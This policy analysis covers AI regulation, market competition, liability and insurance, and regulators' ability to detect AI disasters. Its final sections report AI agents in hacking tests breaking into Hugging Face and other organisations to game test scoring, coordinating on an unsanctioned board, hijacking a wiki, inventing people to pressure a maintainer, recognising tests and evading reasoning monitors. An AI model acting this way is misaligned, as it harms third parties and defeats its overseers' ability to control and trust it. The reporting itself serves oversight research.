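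New York's RAISE Act doesn't take effect until January 1, 2027. It puts similar duties on similar companies, with a shorter deadline for reporting incidents and fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations. A new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee the law.

Colorado's 2024 law covered AI that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or an apartment. It required both the developer and the company using the system to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. The state postponed the law, and in April 2026 xAI sued to stop it, joined by the Justice Department. The following month the legislature replaced the law with a narrower one that takes effect in January 2027. It drops the general duty of care and relies mainly on telling people when AI has influenced an important decision and letting them ask for a human review.

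Colorado is the best example so far of federal pressure weakening a state AI law. But the state's governor and businesses had wanted changes for two years, so Colorado would probably have narrowed the law somewhat anyway.

### What Congress might do

The most developed federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-CA) and Lori Trahan (D-MA) introduced on July 23 with four colleagues from both parties. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) describes the bill as part of the larger House plan whose draft appeared in June.

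The bill would require the largest developers to publish information about their models, manage catastrophic risks, submit to independent audits and report serious incidents. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) explains that smaller developers would have lighter duties, depending on how much they spend on AI research. The sponsors want these standards to prevent a patchwork of state rules.

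The bill appears stricter than the June draft in the power it gives the government over AI models. The draft relied on private audits and gave no agency a veto over a model's release, according to IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*, an analysis from a privacy professionals' association. PolicyRisk's *FRONTIER Act*, a summary by a bill-tracking site, lists an emergency power for the Commerce Secretary to suspend or limit models that pose an imminent catastrophic risk. That power would give actions like the one against Anthropic a clear legal basis.

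The bill went to two House committees the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) showed no further action as of September. The bill will expire when this Congress ends in early January, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

Senate negotiators have a draft but haven't published it. Stan reports that the negotiators are Republican leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chairman Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Their plan would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophes. It would also let a company go to federal court to challenge a decision to block its model, which the voluntary framework provides no clear way to do. The senators still disagree about who should run the safety tests. By mid-September, little chance remained of passing anything before the November elections, according to *Congress' AI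 safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

Democrats won those elections and will control both chambers from January 2027. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects that this could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight, but that state laws would still differ.

Oversight is easier than legislation because it doesn't need the president's signature. Committee chairs can hold hearings on the June letter and subpoena the framework. Senate Democrats had already complained in August about "unpredictable" governance (Gioino, 2026, *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry 'unpredictable' governance*).

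A new law is harder, because Trump can veto it and Congress would need two-thirds of both chambers to override him. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, sees the new Congress as a chance for a modest law that deals with the main concerns without heavy regulation. The most likely bargain combines federal safety requirements, which many Democrats want, with limits on state laws, which the administration has sought since 2025. Both current proposals contain some version of this bargain, but it could fail over how much state law to override, since Democrats from states with AI laws may not want to give them up.

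### Europe, Britain and Japan

The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. The Act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must test such a model for dangerous behavior, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents to regulators.

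The Commission can also order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. It can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times California's largest fine for one violation. The Commission has barely begun to use these powers, so nobody knows yet how strict it will be.

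Europe has loosened another part of the Act. AI systems that help make decisions about hiring, credit, schooling and similar matters count as "high-risk," and their developers must manage risks, keep records and allow human oversight. The EU has postponed these duties from August 2026 to December 2, 2027, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. Companies had complained that the technical standards they needed were not ready. The delay doesn't affect the main duties for the most powerful models.

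Britain has no general AI law. Existing regulators apply their own rules to AI in areas such as medicine and finance. The government's AI Security Institute has tested many leading models, but it needs the companies' agreement to do so and can't block a release. The Labour government promised in 2024 to put binding duties on the developers of the most powerful models, but then repeatedly delayed the bill.

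Japan passed an AI law in 2025, mainly to promote the technology. It calls for companies to cooperate with government policy but has no fines. Officials can investigate serious harm, give guidance and publish their findings, which may influence companies that care about their reputation in Japan. Japan's system is the closest of the four to a deliberate light-touch regime, because a public law sets out how little the government will require.

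### Where policy is permissive, and where it is only unpredictable

The table sorts the main measures by what they control. A disclosure rule requires a company to publish or report information but lets it decide how safe its product should be.

| Measure | Kind of rule | Does it bind developers? | Can a developer know the terms? |
|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. review before release | Safety | Officially voluntary | Only if the government shares them |
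| June 2026 export controls | Safety, by limiting customers | Yes, until June 30 | Not before the letter arrived |
| California frontier law | Mostly disclosure | Yes | Yes |
| New York RAISE Act | Mostly disclosure | From January 2027 | Yes |
| Colorado's replacement law | Mostly disclosure | From January 2027 | Yes |
| FRONTIER Act | Disclosure and safety | No, still a bill | Yes, though it may change |
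| Senate draft | Safety | No | No published text |
| EU duties for powerful models | Safety and disclosure | Yes | Yes |
| EU high-risk duties | Safety and disclosure | From December 2027 or August 2028 | Yes |
| British model testing | Safety | No | By agreement with the institute |
| Japan's AI law | Cooperation and disclosure | Weakly, without fines | Yes |

None of these measures is ordinary economic regulation, so AI still has no counterpart to the old airline fare and route controls.

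The list of trusted partners who receive American models early is the closest thing to an entry control. Roughly 100 organizations had access by August, according to De Mooy, and the government had published no criteria for joining them. A cybersecurity company on the list can find and fix flaws weeks before a competitor that isn't. The list is meant to improve safety, but its effect is partly economic, and a company left off it has the same reason to lobby officials that airlines once had.

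On safety, American policy is permissive toward open models and most closed models below the frontier, and companies can rely on that for now. Policy toward the most capable closed models is harder to classify. The government may ask for nothing, request a delay of a few weeks or stop a model completely, and no public rule lets a developer predict which. *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (Heath, 2026) traces this to an order that rests on broad executive discretion and bypasses ordinary rulemaking. A company can therefore face more risk of interruption in the United States than under a stricter law with clear terms, while the public has no assurance that anyone has checked a particular model.

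## Do competition and liability restrain AI developers?

Competition does much more to hold down AI developers' prices than to limit the risks they take. Customers can choose among several strong models, and the price of a given level of ability has fallen quickly. But a developer that delays a model for more testing may lose customers to one that doesn't. Lawsuits give developers a reason to be careful, but only up to the amount they can pay.

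### Which layers are competitive?

In the AI industry, chipmakers come closest to the position of a company that owns the last available power plant on a hot day and can set its own price. Nvidia has about 90 percent of the market for AI accelerators, the chips that train and run models, according to the Chinese news service Cailian Press. Its best accelerators sell for about $30,000, and its profit margin is 75 percent, roughly 20 percentage points above its nearest competitor's. At that margin, a $30,000 chip costs about $7,500 to make, not counting the cost of designing new chips. Cloud companies want to expand their data centers faster than chipmakers can supply them, which helps keep prices high.

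Buyers of AI chips are looking for other suppliers. About 150 companies are developing the chips, and Google has begun selling its own. Within two days in October, OpenAI said it planned to buy Google's chips and Oracle became the first large cloud company other than Google to offer them, according to the newsletter post *AI* (Parekh, 2026). Anthropic disclosed roughly $400 billion of computing commitments that depend on the same chips.

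Cloud computing is less concentrated. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) reports that businesses spent $168 billion on it in the third quarter of 2026, and that Amazon had 26 percent of the market, Microsoft 19 percent and Google 16 percent. Amazon's share had fallen by three points in a year while Google's had risen by three, and SpaceX and Anthropic entered the top ten for the first time. The market looks healthily competitive, but *AWS vs Azure vs Google Cloud* (Sean, 2026) reports that all three leaders were short of capacity. Tight supply can give even a fairly small company market power, as it did in California's electricity market.

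A shortage of computing power is less dangerous than a shortage of electricity, because a developer can delay training a model by a week. The largest AI companies also reserve computing power years ahead, much as utilities outside California did with electricity. A start-up that rents computers by the hour is less protected from shortages.

The market for models looks most like a busy air route. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) tracks the price of the cheapest model about as capable as GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. That price fell about sixtyfold in 45 months, or by roughly two-thirds every year. Better chips and software would have lowered costs under a monopoly too, but a monopolist could have kept more of the savings. Prices can also rise. In August 2026 the Chinese developer DeepSeek raised its charges for a model's output to between 2.3 and 4.6 times their previous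 level.

The leading AI developer may change less often than frequent model launches suggest. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares models on an index of their abilities. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was the first public closed model to reach 323 points, in June, and its successor was the first to reach 337, in September. A third Anthropic model led with 368 points on December 3, though other companies may have led between those dates. Popularity can also be stable. Google received the most requests through OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many models, for 51 weeks before DeepSeek overtook it in August.

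Competitors close behind the leader probably do more to hold down prices than changes in which company leads. On December 3 the best open model matched the score that the leading closed model had reached 93 days earlier. Other major open models were roughly two to six months behind when they came out. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the newest open models can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast. Half of the developers in Mozilla's survey used both open and closed models, so many customers already have an alternative in place.

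The gap is wider for some kinds of work. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that open models trail by six to seven months at hacking. On an expert-graded test of professional work, Fable 5 led the open model Kimi K3 by 92 points, which implies that graders would prefer Fable 5's work about 63 percent of the time. Developers may also have stronger unreleased models, so the true gap could be wider.

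Models are less like air routes in that a developer can't recover what it spent training a model nobody wants, so the threat of entry is weaker than in the theory of contestable markets. Fu and Phillips-Robins note that a model costs a great deal to develop and relatively little to offer to each additional customer. A price war could therefore leave several companies unable to cover their costs.

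Brookings expects shrinking profits on models to push developers into applications, where they can build AI into a customer's daily work and make it hard to switch. Starting an application company is easy, since anyone can rent a model. But Google includes its Gemini model in Gmail, so an independent email assistant has to compete with one that users already have. Google's advantage resembles the one an airline has at its own hub, and it could leave customers with fewer choices than the number of applications suggests.

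### How competition can shorten testing

Suppose a new model will earn its developer an extra $10 million a day until a rival matches it, and the rival will be ready in 90 days. Another month of testing would use up 30 of those days and cost the developer $300 million. If there were no rival, the developer would earn the same money a month later and lose very little.

Suppose extra testing would cost a developer $300 million in profit and lower the chance of a serious failure by one percentage point. If such a failure would cost the developer $10 billion and everyone else $50 billion, the testing is worth $100 million to the developer and $600 million to society as a whole. The developer will skip the testing because it would lose more profit than it gains, even though the benefit to society is twice the cost.

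The developer loses by waiting while a rival doesn't. If both had to test for an extra month, the developer would keep its 90-day lead. This is one reason a company might welcome a binding rule that it wouldn't follow alone. Airlines compete under such a rule, because none can fly an airliner the FAA hasn't certified.

Competition can also make developers more careful. A business won't keep paying for a model that deletes its files, just as a nuclear plant's owner won't tolerate constant breakdowns. This pressure works for failures that customers notice quickly, but it does little about a model that helps someone attack a stranger, because the stranger isn't the customer.

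Some evidence suggests that competition has shortened testing, though much of it comes from insiders and opponents. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given some testers only days to examine its newest models, compared with six months for GPT-4. One person who had tested GPT-4 said some of its dangerous abilities had appeared only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it. That could explain some of the change, but automated tests mainly find what their designers thought to look for.

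The same month, OpenAI revised its safety policy to say that it might adjust its own requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It promised to acknowledge any such change publicly. The revision shows how one developer's choices could affect another's, though it doesn't show that OpenAI has lowered its standards.

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1, 2026. The state's attorney general blamed harm to users on an "insatiable quest to win the AI arms race." The state also alleges that OpenAI suppressed internal safety warnings, according to the Associated Press (2026). No court has yet tested these claims.

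However, Anthropic limited its release of Mythos, even though a wider release would presumably have brought in more money. So competition doesn't force every developer to release every model immediately. But Anthropic was well ahead in hacking ability at the time, and a company with a close rival might have been less willing to delay.

### When the damage is larger than the company

Suppose a company has $100 million in assets, and a failure of its product would do $1 billion of damage. A safety measure costing $5 million would cut the chance of that failure from 2 percent to 1 percent. The measure would reduce the expected damage by $10 million, so it is worth its cost. But the company can lose only its $100 million, so the measure would reduce its own expected loss by $1 million. The company therefore saves money by skipping the measure, even if courts are certain to hold it liable.

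The company would need at least $500 million at stake before the measure paid for itself. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, after a 1986 article by Steven Shavell. The problem resembles the insolvent savings and loan's gamble, except that the AI company can be solvent and need only be small compared with the harm it could do.

Character.AI's bankruptcy shows how little can remain for people who sue an AI developer. Its app let people talk with chatbots that played characters, and many of its users were teenagers. Investors once valued the company at over $1 billion. Families sued, alleging that its chatbots had pushed children toward self-harm and suicide. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that the company settled several of those suits early in 2026. It filed for bankruptcy on October 12, according to its *Chapter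 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026).

The company reported a winning bid of just over $32 million for the platform in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The cash part was $24.7 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney offered another $20 million for a license to some of the technology and for certain legal claims. Both sales still needed a judge's approval in early December.

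The two bids total about $52 million. If people with claims against the company won $200 million in total, they would get at most 26 cents on the dollar from the bids, and only after the bankruptcy costs and any secured lenders were paid. A buyer can usually take over a bankrupt business free of its old debts, so the app could keep running while the people it allegedly harmed divide what the buyer paid.

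It isn't clear how much the lawsuits contributed to Character.AI's bankruptcy. The families who settled were also suing Google, which could easily afford to pay and joined the settlements. Google had paid $2.7 billion to license Character.AI's technology in 2024, according to AiSeek's *Character.AI Enters Bankruptcy Sale Process, Proposes to Sell Some Assets to Disney* (2026). Much of that money went to Character.AI's shareholders. A large valuation or a profitable deal therefore offers victims little protection unless the money stays in the company.

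### What can a state win in court?

OpenAI is much larger, so its ability to pay is less of an obstacle to suing it than proving and measuring the harm. On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company over the July incident in which its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Bonta alleges that OpenAI endangered the public and misled people about its safety practices. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but publicly disclosed only 27.

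California Attorney General Rob Bonta is seeking $2,500 from each of two OpenAI entities for every violation of the state's Unfair Competition Law. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the total would be $400,000, a negligible amount for OpenAI. If it counted each of a million misled customers as a violation, the total would be $5 billion. Companies have difficulty planning for a fine when the possible amounts differ so much.

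The rest of the case could matter more. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta also calls OpenAI's conduct a public nuisance and wants a judge to order changes in how the company works. An ordinary victim has to wait for an injury before seeking compensation. The Hugging Face attack exposed five customer datasets, so compensation would probably be small even if the incident revealed a serious danger. A court order could address that danger before it caused a larger loss.

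OpenAI's spokesperson told Boone that the suit singles out one company for a problem every major AI lab has found. The company says it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. Its complaint about being singled out has some merit, since a court order would bind OpenAI but not its competitors. Judges also have no staff of AI inspectors, so they would have to rely on experts the two sides hire.

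Florida is seeking up to $10,000 per violation in a suit that includes claims of negligence and strict liability, according to PPC Land (2026). Under strict liability, a company must pay for harm from a defective product even if it was careful. Florida also wants to hold Altman personally liable, which would expose his assets as well as the company's, though even a very rich executive couldn't pay for a catastrophe.

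### Why insurers are backing away

Insurance could solve part of the judgment-proof problem, because an insurer can pay claims that would bankrupt its customer. The insurer also has a reason to inspect the customer and charge more for risky practices. For years ordinary business policies covered losses from AI simply because nothing in them excluded such losses, a situation insurers call "silent AI."

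In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes coverage for injuries, property damage and harms such as defamation if they arise from a system that produces text, images, audio, video or code. Insurers have increasingly asked state regulators for permission to use these exclusions (Jergler 2026, *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*). Nobody knows yet how many policies will include them.

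Insurers worry that one AI mistake can produce many claims at once. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons 2026) gives the example of an AI camera that checks products on a factory line. A badly adjusted camera could approve thousands of bad units, whereas a tired human inspector might miss one.

AI accidents are also harder to insure when many customers use the same model, because one failure can affect them all at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 businesses, each with a 1 percent chance of a claim in a given year. If their accidents are unrelated, the insurer can expect about ten claims a year and will almost never see more than twenty. If they all use the same AI model and it fails for everyone together, the average is still ten a year, but on average 99 years in 100 have no claims and one has a thousand. The insurer has to be able to survive that year, and it has almost no history from which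 to estimate how likely it is.

While some insurers are excluding AI from their policies, Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates* describes British insurers that now explicitly promise to cover it. Saini (2026), in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*, quotes the head of the insurance broker Marsh warning that broad exclusions would cause "real confusion." Insurers handled hacking in a similar way about twenty years ago, first excluding it from ordinary policies and then selling separate coverage.

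If AI follows that path, the exclusions could lead to better insurance. Until then, businesses that use AI may be uninsured for losses they think are covered. Insurers that exclude AI also lose their reason to demand safer systems, just as insurers lost theirs when they stopped covering steamboat explosions.

### Could government support act like deposit insurance?

No government insures loans to AI developers the way it insures bank deposits, so lenders have a reason to check whether a developer is sound. A failing developer can't raise unlimited money from people who don't care how it is spent, as the savings and loans did, which makes a repeat of that crisis less likely.

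Investors could still come to expect a rescue. Suppose a developer wants to borrow $10 billion for a year and has a 10 percent chance of failing and repaying nothing. Lenders who expect no rescue would need about $1.1 billion in extra interest to cover that risk. If they think the government would repay them in four out of five failures, they would need only about $200 million. The expected rescue would save the developer about $900 million without any law or public spending, and lenders would have much less reason to monitor the developer.

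Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac borrowed cheaply for years because investors assumed the government would back their debts. In November 2025 OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, suggested that the government might help guarantee the financing of AI chips, then said the company wasn't seeking a guarantee. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, ruled out a federal bailout, arguing that the country had at least five leading developers, so others could replace one that failed.

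Competition makes it easier for a government to keep a promise not to rescue a failing AI developer. The promise would be harder to keep if several developers got into trouble together, or if the government relied on one of them for defense. A failure could also spread to the chip and cloud companies to which developers have made commitments. Wiping out shareholders in any rescue would keep owners somewhat cautious, but it would not do the same for lenders.

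A government could also support a developer's debts without compensating the people it harms, or compensate those people and let the developer fail. Only the expectation of debt support would clearly make it cheaper for the developer to take risks.

### Making developers carry more of the loss

Under strict liability, victims wouldn't have to prove that a developer was careless, which is difficult when the evidence is inside the company. But strict liability wouldn't fix the example above, because the company would still have only $100 million to lose. It could even lead developers to move dangerous work to companies with little to lose. Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins found signs of this in 1990, when they linked wider liability for long-term hazards to growth in the number of small firms in dangerous industries. Small AI companies, however, complain that the cost of defending one lawsuit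 could ruin them even if they won.

A minimum capital requirement deals with the problem more directly. If the company had to keep $500 million available, it would have enough to lose to make the $5 million safety measure worthwhile. The capital would have to be cash or something similar, since both the goodwill of the savings and loans and Character.AI's valuation were worth little when creditors needed them. Tying the amount to the damage a product might do would answer much of the objection that most start-ups could never raise $500 million. A company offering a recipe app, for example, would need none.

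Compulsory insurance would cover damages that a small company couldn't pay itself. In the same example, a fair premium for $1 billion of coverage is $20 million without the safety measure and $10 million with it, so the company would spend $5 million on the measure to save $10 million in premiums. Congress used a mild version of this approach in 1980, when it raised the amount of insurance that trucking companies had to carry.

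Mandatory insurance can work only if insurers can tell whether a developer is careful and are willing to sell the coverage. Their current exclusions suggest that many would be unwilling, and *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reports no clear standard in the market. If no insurer will cover a new company without a safety record, requiring insurance amounts to banning the company. A large developer could avoid this by setting aside its own money.

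Nuclear liability law offers a compromise. Since 1957 American law has limited what reactor owners must pay after an accident, partly because private insurers wouldn't accept an unlimited risk they had no experience with. Each plant site now carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of every reactor in the country must contribute up to about $158 million per reactor, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. This arrangement provides far more money for victims than one plant's owner might have, and it gives owners a reason to care about safety at one another's plants.

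The weakness of the American nuclear system is that plant owners aren't liable for damage above a set limit. Japan's government estimated in 2016 that the Fukushima disaster would cost about $190 billion, roughly twelve times that limit. Removing the limit wouldn't necessarily help, however. Japanese law made the plant's owner liable for all the damage, but the company couldn't pay, and the government had to take it over. American owners also answer to resident inspectors, so liability was never their only reason to be careful.

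Setting contributions to a similar AI fund would be harder because AI developers differ more than reactors do, ranging from frontier companies to ten-person start-ups. Equal contributions would shut out the start-ups, and contributions based only on revenue would charge too little to a small company with a dangerous model. Exempting all small companies would exempt some of those least able to pay for the harm they cause. Contributions based on a model's abilities would be fairer, but somebody independent would have to measure those abilities.

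Open models are the hardest to include in any of these plans. Their developers may earn nothing from a copy that someone else misuses, and many of them are outside the reach of American courts. Mozilla reports that eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter in August 2026 were open, and that Chinese developers had built seven of those eight. An American company that paid for insurance would have to compete with models that are a few months behind and whose developers pay nothing for insurance. Customers might accept a modest extra cost for a better model and a developer they could sue, but if the cost were large, some would switch to a developer from whom the people harmed could never collect damages.

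## Can the present AI regime detect and contain a rare disaster?

Under the present regime, officials would probably learn of a dangerous AI failure late, because they depend on companies to find and disclose their own problems. In July 2026 AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test at OpenAI. OpenAI didn't realize this until a week after the attack ended, and no American law required it to tell the public. Officials can have a model switched off if it runs on its developer's own computers, but they first have to learn that something is wrong. Unlike at nuclear plants, they have no inspectors inside AI companies.

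### Which disasters are plausible?

The 2026 International AI Safety Report, an assessment by experts, sorts the dangers of frontier models into three types, according to the Center for American Progress. People can misuse a model, for example to hack or to make biological weapons. A model can malfunction, in the worst case by escaping its developers' control. Wide use of AI can also harm society, for example by eliminating many jobs. Mass job losses could be extremely costly, but they would show up in monthly employment statistics, so governments would have some warning.

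The evidence is strongest for hacking. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including cyberattacks and attempts at biological misuse. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency saw a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks from September. The agency found these attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not novel, and thought good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. So AI is clearly making ordinary attacks more common, but it is less clear that anyone could use it to shut down a country's power grid.

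The evidence on biological weapons is harder to interpret. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) ran a randomized trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. AI help made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks. But the trial used models from mid-2025, and a trained biologist might benefit more from a model than a novice. By September 2026, Anthropic was treating Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the company's risk threshold for known chemical and biological weapons.

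Until recently, evidence on whether models might escape control came mostly from laboratory tests, and some of it was reassuring. In April, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) reported in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* that they had examined four frontier models and found no confirmed cases of a model sabotaging safety research. By July, agents were attacking real companies. The incidents show that agents will sometimes break out of their limits to finish a task, but not that AI systems want power for themselves, since these agents were pursuing tasks that people had given them. An investigator of the July attack, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called it "a major warning shot" and thought it might be the last one.

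### Who noticed the 2026 incidents?

OpenAI had switched off its models' usual safeguards to accurately measure how well they could hack. It meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, found that about 1,200 agents communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had received impossible tasks. The agents attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored so that they could trick the scoring system.

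Hugging Face detected the intrusion, shut it down on its own and announced it on July 16. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer, to find out whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI began to suspect its own agents after an internal alert on July 19, found the evidence on July 20 and publicly took responsibility on July 21. The activity leading up to the attack had begun in May, and OpenAI later acknowledged that some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

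OpenAI invited METR to investigate but set the terms. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at the company. OpenAI chose the dates they could examine and could remove any nonpublic information from their report. They could not examine OpenAI's own investigation, its planned fixes or a later break-in to its own systems. METR took no payment. It acknowledged that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in had influenced some drafting and editing decisions, but it stood by its conclusions. The report provides good evidence about what the agents did but very little about whether OpenAI's managers handled the warning signs properly.

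OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company began reviewing about 141,000 test runs on July 23 and found three incidents the next day, the earliest from April. Claude models had broken into the systems of three organizations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. Anthropic could reach only two of the organizations at first, and neither had noticed the break-in.

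The search missed a fourth case, which Anthropic found in August while gathering records for METR, about seven months after it happened. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million records and found no others as serious. It has given METR much wider access than OpenAI did, initially for eight weeks with an option to extend.

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also had an incident that month, during a hacking test in which it had deliberately given models internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs, 17 of them by Claude Mythos 5. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure the volunteer who maintained it, who refused. The activity began on July 25, and the institute's general security monitoring flagged it on July 28. Staff stopped the test within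 an hour, published an account a week later and planned an outside review by METR.

AISI was much faster than the two companies, but it found the problem because one agent's internet traffic looked unusual. It had no monitoring designed to watch the test itself. The institute also admits that it had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that decision quickly enough, which suggests that government testers can fall behind the technology even when they have no product to sell.

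### Did any law require disclosure?

California's frontier law requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, but it defines them narrowly. According to a California Assembly analysis, they include a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury, and a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, unless this deception happens in a test designed to bring it out. OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking rather than deception, so a lawyer might argue that the exception didn't apply. But an official from the state's Office of Emergency Services testified in August that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold," Mission Local reports. The law didn't cover Anthropic's incidents either.

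The European Union requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents without undue delay, but only once a model is on the market. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was an internal prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release. Britain has no general AI law that would have required AISI to publish anything.

Another OpenAI case shows how much the European rule depends on the developer. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI agents took over an abandoned German wiki and used it for two months to exchange messages. Outside researchers discovered the activity. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that OpenAI's leaders knew about it weeks before the company confirmed it in September. OpenAI filed a report with the European Commission, which would not say when it received the report. The voluntary code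 that OpenAI has signed sets deadlines of five days for cybersecurity breaches and fifteen for serious harm, but it isn't obvious that either deadline applies to an incident in which nobody lost anything.

Earlier regulators who relied on companies' own reports usually had trouble because someone at the company knew more than the regulator did. Boeing employees acting for the FAA knew about the troubling simulator test, and savings and loans could report goodwill as capital. OpenAI, by contrast, couldn't report the attack for at least the first days afterward because it hadn't noticed it. A duty to report incidents will therefore achieve little unless companies must also watch for them.

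### When a model suspects a test

Tests before release are supposed to catch dangerous behavior before it does damage, but a model may behave differently when it detects signs of a test. For years, software in Volkswagen's diesel cars recognized official emissions tests and fully controlled pollution only while they lasted. Volkswagen's engineers designed the software to do this, whereas an AI model might learn to act differently during tests without anyone intending it.

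The newest models very often suspect that they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in a trial of an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered in 96 percent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it does what its developers intend. According to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognizing tests and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

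Suppose a model does something dangerous in 1 percent of tasks when it suspects a test and in 10 percent when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 96 percent of trials, testers will measure a rate of about 1.4 percent. If it suspects a test in only 10 percent of its ordinary tasks, the real rate is about 9 percent. Running a thousand times as many trials would not help, because the testers would measure the wrong rate more precisely.

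The opposite error can also occur. A model that thinks its surroundings are fake may do things it would refuse to do to real people, as a person might in a video game. Anthropic at first explained its incidents in roughly this way and called them closer to operational failures than to failures of the models.

In September Anthropic changed its mind after its researchers reran parts of the most serious incident, in which Mythos 5 had published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed. When the researchers edited the record to make it clearer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged a greater chance of harm but mostly continued. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had been interpreting the evidence in whatever way let it continue.

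Anthropic also simulated the same situation. Mythos 5 was willing to do something severely harmful about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for two newer models. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that they were in a simulation. Their lower rate is encouraging, but it is hard to know what they would do on the real internet.

None of Anthropic's tests before release had warned of misbehavior this serious. Developers can instead monitor models while they work, and the company found that its new live monitors reliably catch this kind of behavior. But another new monitor, which reviews a model's reasoning afterward, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's claim that everything was simulated. A bank examiner makes a similar mistake by accepting a bank's own valuation of its loans.

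### Why driverless cars are easier to supervise

A company needs state permits to run driverless taxis in California, it can recall cars with faulty software, and every mile adds to its safety record. Waymo's cars give more than half a million rides a week. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) describes the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, which found 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. Waymo has an interest in that result, but chance can't explain a gap that large over so many miles.

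California still barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on November 11, 2026. Several had entered a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says there were no collisions or injuries. The state could act before anyone was hurt because the errors happened in public, in front of the police. It could also limit the ban to freeways, so the cars kept running on city streets.

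If Waymo's cars are also safer on freeways, the ban will lead to some injuries among passengers who go back to human drivers. But a car that is much safer on average can still handle an unusual situation badly, and a faulty software update could affect the whole fleet at once. Mileage is weak evidence about that kind of failure. Waymo had issued two recalls by the end of November, one of which still had no fix, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

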